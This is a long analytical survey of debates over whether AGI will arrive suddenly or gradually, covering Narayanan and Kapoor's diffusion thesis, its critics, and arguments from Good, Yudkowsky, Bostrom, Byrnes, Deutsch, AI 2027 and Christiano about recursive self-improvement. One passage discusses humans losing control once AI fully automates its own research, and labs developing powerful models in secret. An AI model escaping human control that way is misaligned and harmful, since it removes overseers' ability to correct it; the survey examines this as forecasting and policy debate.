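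Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a real milestone. Nobody who saw the explosion could doubt that the bomb worked, and it affected the war and world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI's arrival to be less obvious and its effects less immediate.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much better version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web and run code while it reasoned. This version always finds the right page and can download any program it needs. If asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and beats every human. It would outdo people at enough tasks to meet some definitions of AGI, but it still couldn't learn a new skill on the job, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it would fail badly at a lot of real work. Its maker could truthfully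 announce AGI, but other businesses would have no reason to change their plans.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a better definition would help. If the definition is a set of tests, developers will train for the tests. If it requires humanlike inner workings, such as a causal understanding of the world, nobody knows how to check for them. They find the definition in OpenAI's charter more useful because it refers to economically valuable work, but nobody can measure that in a laboratory. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on the model and partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. People could therefore recognize AGI only in retrospect, after AI had spread through the economy.

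The dispute over GPT-6 Astra fits this account, since nobody could point to an observation that settled whether it was AGI.

A change can be enormous without having a clear starting date. Nobody can name the year in which Britain became industrial. In a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen isn't convinced that AGI is a well-defined concept and sees "a continuum rather than a discrete point", yet he readily accepts the idea of very powerful AI. The lack of a threshold is a good reason not to plan around a date, but it doesn't show that the effects will be slow.

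### Whether human intelligence is general

LeCun makes a more basic objection to the concept in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder and two colleagues. He argues that humans aren't general either, so they can't serve as a model for "general" intelligence. Evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and they can't easily see the limits of their own abilities. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program plays far better. On this view, Carlsen is just less bad than other humans at a game that isn't especially hard.

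Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but most possible problems, such as memorizing a trillion random digits, are of no interest to anyone. Humans can handle a wide range of the problems people care about, and Hassabis and Musk can reasonably call that general.

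Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. A method does well because it suits a particular class of problems. The theorem rules out a system that is best at everything, but it allows one that does well on all the problems that matter to people, because those problems share a lot of structure.

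They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a better goal. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and could also do tasks that people can't do at all. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns a new task. Suppose one system can do 100 jobs but needs a year to learn another, while a second can do only ten but learns a new one every day and forgets nothing. The first would score ten times as high on a test of present skill, but the second would match it in 90 days.

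Adaptability is a sensible thing to measure, but it gives little reason to expect slow change. A machine that could learn the habits of a new workplace in a day would remove much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Change could then be rapid whether or not people called the machine AGI.

### Whom the term serves

Other critics focus on the people who use these terms. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview for the French newspaper *Libération* (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). He thinks the heads of AI companies want attention, and an excuse to give shareholders when they miss their targets. He was just as dismissive of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who, in Jordan's summary, believes that researchers have worked out how the brain learns, that they can reproduce this in silicon, and that many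 copies could pool what they learn and so become superintelligent. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. They aren't equally weak, though, since engineers copy trained networks every day, while it is doubtful that anyone understands how the brain learns.

Hanna and Bender charge that most definitions of AGI suit the financial interests of whoever offers them. This criticism is strongest against announcements of AGI, because a vague threshold lets a company choose when to declare that it has reached AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI. The criticism matters much less for results that outsiders can check, such as a mathematical proof.

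Jordan also expects companies to adopt AI by running Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic. He thinks both firms could collapse as a result. If he is right, their investors would lose a great deal of money, but AI might spread faster because it would cost less.

### The stages between a discovery and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting slow effects comes from the study of earlier technologies. They call the development of new AI methods invention, and the development of products that use those methods innovation. Diffusion follows, and they divide it into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organizations and laws. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gave an example and a yardstick for each stage, along with the obstacles to speed:

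| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with built-in AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable models can be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
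| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

AI researchers have long crowded around fashionable ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades as a result. The number of AI papers now doubles in less than two years, but this may not solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, which analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

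Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and the driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because engineers couldn't safely put vast numbers of unfinished cars on the road. Organizations can take even longer to adapt to new technology. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they reorganized production around it, and air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

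Some arithmetic shows why a better model may then make little difference. If AI speeds up a share p of some work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a software project takes ten months, four for writing the code and six for deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to use it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 months, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even with instant coding it would take six months, so any further gain has to come from speeding up the other work.

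Narayanan also thinks that slow adoption holds back invention. On his account, AI has largely finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out that developers would then have to wait for systems to fail in real use before they could learn from the failures, and that people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. This is the boldest part of the theory because it is a claim about how fast AI itself can improve, as well as how fast it affects the economy.

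### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2026

By 2026 software engineering had become the obvious test of how quickly AI's effects spread, because AI is more capable there than in other professions and few regulations restrict its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) concluded that there was already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs begin once AI reaches some threshold of capability. They divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI compresses only the executing. In their view, companies that blamed AI for large layoffs, such as the payments firm Block, which cut 4,000 jobs, were mostly giving a fashionable excuse.

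In September, Narayanan commented on data from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, about how much of the company's work AI now does. By then, AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies were shipping products moderately faster, but they still needed engineers, and he saw no clear improvement for users. He expects much the same in most office jobs even after AI can do every task that anyone can specify, because people will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to write down. This prediction is difficult to test because almost any work left to humans, however little, could count as work between tasks. Measuring how many hours people spend on that work would be more informative.

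In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that anything a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor had admitted in a footnote to their 2025 guide that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. That exception is now part of the main statement of the thesis.

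Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Three of them joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025). Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything more cheaply and quickly. They also agreed that the world would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed such AI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can build it without a long period of feedback from the outside world. Their opponents think it will more likely than not arrive within the decade.

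### How fast AI is spreading

A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after they went on sale. But people used AI for just 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, for an estimated gain in labor productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. If people used AI for half of all working hours and the benefit per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by 12.5%. Spread over ten years, this large gain would add only a little over 1% a year.

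Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to AI from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the group behind AI 2027, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

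Other figures show how quickly the number of users has grown. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a year later it apparently had only 200 million. They think the early users were curious people trying it out, and that two months is too short for users to reorganize their work around a new tool.

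In 2024 and 2025, many people used AI but few used it intensively. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but it is weak evidence against AI 2027, which also predicts fairly gradual diffusion until strong AGI arrives. The two theories' predictions about productivity differ only after that.

### The replies

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters. Much of their evidence concerns courts and hospitals, where most prediction tools still use decades-old statistical methods. One widely sold AI tool for hospitals missed two thirds of sepsis cases. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install such a tool, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without anyone's approval, because it responds to ordinary language and fits into the job much as a human assistant would. The group concludes that the people who adopt AI most aggressively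 will determine how fast it spreads.

This is convincing where one person or firm can act alone and gain an advantage over slower rivals, but less so where a slow institution has to give permission. A bold drug company can design a medicine in a week, but it still can't sell it until the trials are over.

The group's answer on self-driving cars is better. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take the two decades that engineers needed. Current methods need a great deal of data, and better ones might need much less. Teenagers start with years of experience of seeing and moving, but they still need far less driving data than the cars did. If AI learned as efficiently as people do, Narayanan's argument about learning by doing would be much weaker. Some delays would remain, because measuring a drug's effects after five years takes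 at least five years.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because of wishful thinking, a wish the paper's author shares. It calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. People probably do find the essay reassuring, but that doesn't make it wrong.

The philosopher Dan Williams tries to work out how much the doubts establish. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims:

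1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and this will dramatically speed up progress.
2. The process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade.

Williams is skeptical of all three claims, partly because together they predict the largest and fastest transformation in history, starting within a few years, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a fair starting point, but a low initial probability has to rise as evidence comes in, and some of the evidence is extraordinary. Williams himself reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A year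 earlier, both sides in the *Asterisk* statement had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Because a person took part in the proof, that forecast hasn't strictly failed, but it no longer looks safe.

Williams also concedes that none of the reasons for doubt is decisive. Even if they are all correct, they show only that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual than its prophets think. The best of these reasons don't count against the direction of change. This concession matters in practice because a transformation that takes forty years instead of four would still happen within the working lives of people now in school.

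### Whether slow diffusion restrains AI companies

Most of the obstacles to diffusion are missing inside AI companies. Their staff are experts, few regulations apply to their internal work, and they can start using a new model as soon as it exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Williams cites an assessment by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because of AI. The two comparisons use different baselines, but they suggest that eight times the code goes with roughly twice the progress. Narayanan's bottlenecks therefore seem to exist inside AI companies too, though they didn't prevent the speedup.

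*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats faster improvement of models and faster change in society as separate questions. Slow diffusion through society can still hold back the laboratories if they need data from outside. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asks what follows if AGI can't be developed "in an ivory tower". Work inside the laboratory may be enough for mathematics and programming. But to learn how to run a hospital ward, an AI system probably needs experience of hospital wards, and hospitals decide when it gets that experience.

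Money is another constraint. AI companies pay for computing power with revenue and money from investors who expect revenue later. If customers adopt AI slowly, or switch to free models as Jordan predicts, the companies will eventually have less to spend on chips. But investors have been willing to fund them years in advance, so a laboratory could make a lot of progress before it ran short of money.

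Narayanan and Kapoor hope that slow diffusion will give society time to respond, because the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to act on the world, which depends on what people allow it to do. But a company that hands its research over to AI has already deployed it and given it power, perhaps without anyone outside knowing. Narayanan accepts that humans could lose control at the point of full recursive self-improvement, and thinks regulators should focus on that rather than on limiting computing power. He and Kapoor also agree with the AI 2027 team that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

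## The case for a sudden break

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their thesis for AI systems that build better AI systems. Many people who expect a sudden break start from that possibility. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

### Good's argument and its hidden premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has three steps:

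1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the third step depends on an unstated assumption that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable. After fifty generations, the latest machine is about 117 times as capable as the first. If each gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% better than the first. Good's first two steps hold in both cases. They also hold however long each generation takes. If every generation needs a new chip factory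 that takes four years to build, fifty generations take 200 years.

Another gap is that thousands of people work together to design today's AI, and a machine that outdoes any one of them may not outdo the whole group. Making copies of the machine mostly closes this gap, provided there are enough computers to run them.

Good also believed that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. So he shared LeCun's and Sutton's premise about how superhuman AI would begin, but expected an intelligence explosion to follow.

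### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the returns to intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the hidden premise into a question that evidence could answer, namely how much more intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. According to MIRI's announcement of the report, *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013), several people had written formulas for sharp speedups in economic growth, but hardly anyone had treated Good's idea formally. Yudkowsky proposed that each side draw a curve of the returns it expects from self-improvement and state which curves it thinks history rules out.

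One of Yudkowsky's examples is Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a critic's blog post, quotes his account of meeting Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a graph showing when $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times as powerful, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky wanted to know why the trend wouldn't change, since human engineers had produced it and engineers with far more powerful minds should produce a faster one. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's graph, though even brilliant engineers would have to wait for experiments and factories.

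Yudkowsky expects the returns to be high because he thinks human brains are very inefficient, and human institutions even more so. If so, an AI could become much better at AI research than the people who built it, and use that skill to improve itself.

Nick Bostrom expressed the question as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

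Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. If effort grows tenfold, progress doubles in speed when each gain becomes five times as hard, but falls to half its speed when each gain becomes twenty times as hard. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply once the system did most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. For example, a system that had just learned to read as well as a person could quickly absorb much of what people have written.

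LLMs have already used up much of that gain, since they learn from human text long before they match people at everything. The ratio only describes what the speed of take-off depends on, so it can't show that take-off will be fast.

### The argument from human evolution

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar basic structure. Yet humans have been to the moon, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends on human decisions. Yudkowsky and others conclude that a modest change in a mind's design can vastly increase its power, and that the same could happen with AI.

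Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that extra brain tissue became more valuable, presumably because the wiring improved. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution favors a larger brain only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. If each addition had helped less than the one before, growth should have stopped early, but it continued. He doesn't think this shows how much intelligence a given increase in brain size adds.

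Paul Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. Chimpanzees hardly needed the ability to invent and teach, so evolution could have missed large, easy improvements to it for millions of years. Once circumstances began to favor that ability, it improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model more useful and take the easy improvements as they find them. This reply is strong for abilities that developers can measure and know how to train, but weaker for continual learning, which they have wanted for years without knowing how to achieve it.

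Another reply, like Patel's answer to Sutton, attributes much of the human leap to culture. A species can make the transition to culture only once, and LLMs already start with culture's written record. On this view, AI will not make a second leap of the same kind.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues against a sudden take-off on the grounds that brains are already efficient and progress in intelligence is mostly smooth. Some readers objected that the same reasoning, applied before humans appeared, would have led to the wrong conclusion that no animal could far surpass the others. Even so, one reader expected software alone to improve perhaps a hundredfold over six to twelve months, far less than the ten-thousandfold gain in a few days that some stories describe.

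Culture can also make a break more sudden. Humans with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, because they had to accumulate knowledge from almost nothing. A new kind of AI could read that knowledge in its first weeks. The human case suggests that a large jump in ability is possible, but it is only one case, and the size and timing of that jump don't apply to machines.

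### A few deep insights or many small ones

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". They debated it again in person in 2011. They disagreed mainly about what intelligence is made of.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence rests on a few deep insights. A small team that found the last of them could have a working mind before anyone else, and that mind could learn or invent whatever else it needed. Hanson thought competence comes mostly from many small improvements and a huge store of specific knowledge. No team could produce all of that alone, so teams would have to buy from and copy one another, and would advance more or less together.

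Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. The tools were excellent, but the team didn't advance faster than the rest of the computer industry. Yudkowsky answered that the team had left the most important part of the loop, the human brain, unchanged.

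In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson predicted that machine intelligence would change the economy abruptly, and more dramatically than the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

LLMs partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The same basic method works for translation, programming and mathematics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to separate methods for each field. But it needed an industry with thousands of engineers, vast data centers and much of the text humanity has written, so Hanson has been right so far about who builds AI.

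### Byrnes: understanding the brain would cause the break

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks a small team may still make the breakthrough Yudkowsky described. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, agrees with LeCun that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm and that researchers need a new one. LeCun concludes from this that progress will be gradual, but Byrnes concludes that superintelligence will follow within two years, and perhaps within a week, once somebody works out how the brain learns.

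His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. With this one design, people learned to see, speak, farm and build rockets, although most of these skills had no use on the African savannah. The design also has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Byrnes therefore expects a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, but Byrnes argues that if one were correct and complete, programmers could use it to build a system that does everything the cortex does.

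He guesses that such a system could learn from scratch to human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He expects researchers to need between zero and 30 person-years of work to get from the first results that look like progress toward AGI to superintelligence. He estimates that AI 2027 allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

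The small number depends on where he starts counting. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they became useful early. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, so it would look unimpressive for a long time and get little attention until it did something LLMs can't. By then, he argues, researchers would have solved every problem that could keep it from superintelligence. They could make it larger and faster, copy it, and let the copies share what they learned.

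He argues that for a smooth take-off, something must slow the system down after it becomes impressive and before it becomes superintelligent. He can't think what that would be. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 existing papers about the brain.

Byrnes thinks ordinary human effort is enough to cause a sudden break, without AI improving itself, because he expects recalcitrance (Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve) to be very low. He thinks Yudkowsky's emphasis on AI doing AI research is misplaced, because an AI that good at research would already have crossed the important threshold.

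Byrnes also rejects the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, who expect people to do a lot of work to adapt AI to each new use. Many LLM researchers expect AI to do that work. Byrnes expects it to be unnecessary, just as a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without anyone redesigning the human brain.

### Objections to Byrnes

In a comment on *Foom and Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on one graphics card, someone with a large data center should be able to train a less efficient version. Greenblatt expects this to happen more than a year earlier and to produce a system that can automate much of AI research. Improving the method from a thousandth of the brain's efficiency to the brain's level could then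 be the slow step that Byrnes doesn't see.

Greenblatt also denies that a simple core has to lead to quick results. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but getting from that core to the present models took years of work.

AlphaZero is weaker evidence for a sudden break than it seems. Greenblatt estimates from its results that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. A large company could scale up that much quickly, but a researcher with one graphics card couldn't. Go programs as a whole also took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes answered that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that, if so, LLMs will automate a substantial part of human work before the new method arrives, which isn't the scenario Byrnes describes.

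Other readers expected gradual progress because of how the brain evolved. A change survives evolution only if it is useful at the time, so they argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that each helped a little. Researchers might then find these parts one at a time, with steady gains. Another reader disagreed and compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. The same could be true for researchers who copy the brain.

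Some commenters on *Foom and Doom 1* question whether AI researchers have much left to learn from the cortex. One cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already figured out much of how it works. Several quite different network designs also perform about as well as the one LLMs use, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Another commenter replied that all these designs may share the same flaw.

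The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027, thinks a new method would probably continue the existing trend. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) he argues that companies won't switch while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, companies will try the available alternatives, give the best one their enormous computing power and continue from where LLMs stopped, at about the same rate. He thinks the switch could come soon. LLMs are about nine years old, so a rule of thumb called Lindy's law gives an even chance of an equally important advance within the next nine years and a one-in-four chance within three.

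Large companies are already looking for alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes well-funded efforts by LeCun and others. These efforts make an obscure team in a basement less likely to find one first. A sudden jump is still possible, because a company that found the algorithm Byrnes has in mind could run it on far more machines than a small team could.

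Byrnes has adjusted his view of LLMs since 2025. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), recorded in February, he withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau" and admitted that he would have been surprised by how powerful they had become. He still expects them to lag behind people at building new concepts on top of other new concepts over months or years. He doesn't think that millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new data would invent science and technology the way humans did. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) restates the premise behind this view. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning may reshape much of what a model gets from human text.

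In the 2025 essay, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can have an elegant solution and still go unsolved for a long time. Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has since proved it with Claude's help. This makes the limits Byrnes gives LLMs look less secure, though he wasn't using the example to show what they can't do, and one proof that a person took part in doesn't settle what a sealed box of LLMs would invent.

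The more LLMs improve, the smaller the jump his prediction implies, too. He starts counting when the new method does something that LLMs can't, and that threshold rises as they get better. If LLMs come close to superintelligence themselves, a new method may well need only a few person-years to get from the threshold to superintelligence, but the jump above what already existed would be small.

### Deutsch: AGI waits on a philosophical idea

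The physicist David Deutsch also expects one idea to lead to AGI, but he thinks it has to come from philosophy. He made this argument in *Creative blocks* (2012), and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shorter version. He reasoned that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to imitate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. But he thought the field had made no progress in six decades because researchers misunderstood what they were trying to build.

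In Deutsch's view, people differ from all other known things because they can create new explanations. They do it as the philosopher Karl Popper described, by guessing and then criticizing the guess. Deutsch doesn't think anyone can build a mind by treating it as a machine that turns experiences and rewards into ideas. That would rule out Sutton's program as well as LLMs. He thinks researchers first need a theory of how creativity works.

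Like Byrnes, he compares humans with chimpanzees. He thinks humans have this ability and apes don't, so the information needed for it must lie in the small number of genetic differences between them. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough".

Byrnes expects a rapid passage from weak systems to superintelligence. Deutsch describes a different break, from no general intelligence to a machine that is a person. He regards every person as a universal explainer, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained, so he sees no higher kind of mind. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked whether this could be true of adults who can't find the expiry date on a driver's license. Even if Deutsch is right, a million people who each think a hundred times faster than we do would be superhuman in practice.

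Deutsch's claim that there was no progress toward AGI is hard to test, because he counts nothing short of AGI as progress. Byrnes's interviewer said that when he asks Deutsch's followers what AI can't do, they tend to answer that it can't invent general relativity, which almost no human could do either.

### AI 2027: a fast take-off without a single leap

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to superintelligence much closer to Good's. A fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on models that are good at AI research, and each model speeds up work on its successor. Lifland explains in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that more capable systems do research faster, which makes them more capable again. In the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

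The scenario measures the effect with a progress multiplier. If the multiplier is 3, a week of research with AI produces as much improvement in algorithms as three weeks without it, including the time that experiments take. Better algorithms supply only about half of AI progress, and more computing power supplies the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress speeds up by less than the multiplier:

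| Date in the scenario | Multiplier for algorithms | Resulting speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 times |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 times |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| Mid-2027 | 10 | 5.5 times |

The last two multipliers come from summaries of the scenario by Knowt's *AI 2027* and Manuel, in *AI 2027*.

The scenario includes bottlenecks. In March 2027, 200,000 copies of a model write code at thirty times human speed, but research on algorithms goes only four times as fast because there isn't enough computing power for the experiments. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes this as one of two kinds of bottleneck that skeptics expect. The other is obstacles to AI's effects on the outside world. According to a wiki entry on *AI 2027*, the team behind the scenario asked AI researchers how much faster they could work with many AI assistants but no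 extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and the team argues that many such small gains compound.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also accept that the gains run out. With a multiplier of 100, AI could do in 18 to 37 days what would otherwise take five to ten years, but it would then meet the same limits that human researchers would have met. In Bostrom's terms, improvement gets steadily harder, but the effort put into it grows even faster. Whether effort would grow that fast depends on the returns to research, which can be measured, and they are far from certain about the answer. They think the final advance past human ability, which takes most of 2027 in the scenario, could go up to five times faster or slower, so it might last anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also puts full coding automation about three to five years later than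 their earlier model did.

Inside OpenBrain, most of this is continuous. The company keeps updating its models, and the multiplier rises in stages. In March 2027, automated research produces two new methods, one of which gives the model a better memory. These are the closest thing to a leap, but they raise the multiplier only from 3 to 4.

People outside OpenBrain could see a jump, because the company keeps its best models private for a time. A customer comparing one public release with the next may see a large difference that the company's researchers watched develop over several months. The effects on the physical world come later, in 2028, when robots begin to build more robots.

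Speed also makes a small lead more important. OpenBrain's rivals start three to nine months behind. With a multiplier of 10, a six-month lead equals five years of progress on algorithms by human researchers.

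## The case for progress that is continuous but fast

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, without one great leap. Paul Christiano made the general case against such a leap in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would eventually make economic growth explosive. But he expected weaker AI to change the world before anyone built a vastly powerful machine, while Yudkowsky pictured that machine being built in a fairly ordinary world.

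### The slightly worse machine

Christiano's basic argument is short:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military power.
3. So incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that AI is already changing very fast.

He thinks this pattern has held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also applies it to Good's intelligence explosion. Before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, so research should speed up a little before it speeds up a lot.

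The essay is also the source of his test for a slow take-off, a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one as well. If output doubles in T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year:

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
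| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose the economy's growth rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and then 96%. Output rises about 2.2-fold over the four years from 6% to 48%, so this counts as a slow take-off under Christiano's test, even though the economy goes from normal growth to nearly doubling in a year within five years. The test excludes growth that jumps straight from 3% to thousands of percent.

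Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, looked for historical periods that would have failed a test of this kind. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. This period still passes, because output had already doubled during the 1,200 years ending in 1200. A take-off that failed Christiano's test would therefore be unusual even compared with earlier economic revolutions.

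When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky mainly attacked the second premise. He argued that a machine can contain 95% of the ideas of a later one and have almost none of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't airplanes that flew 80% slower. No currency in use a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

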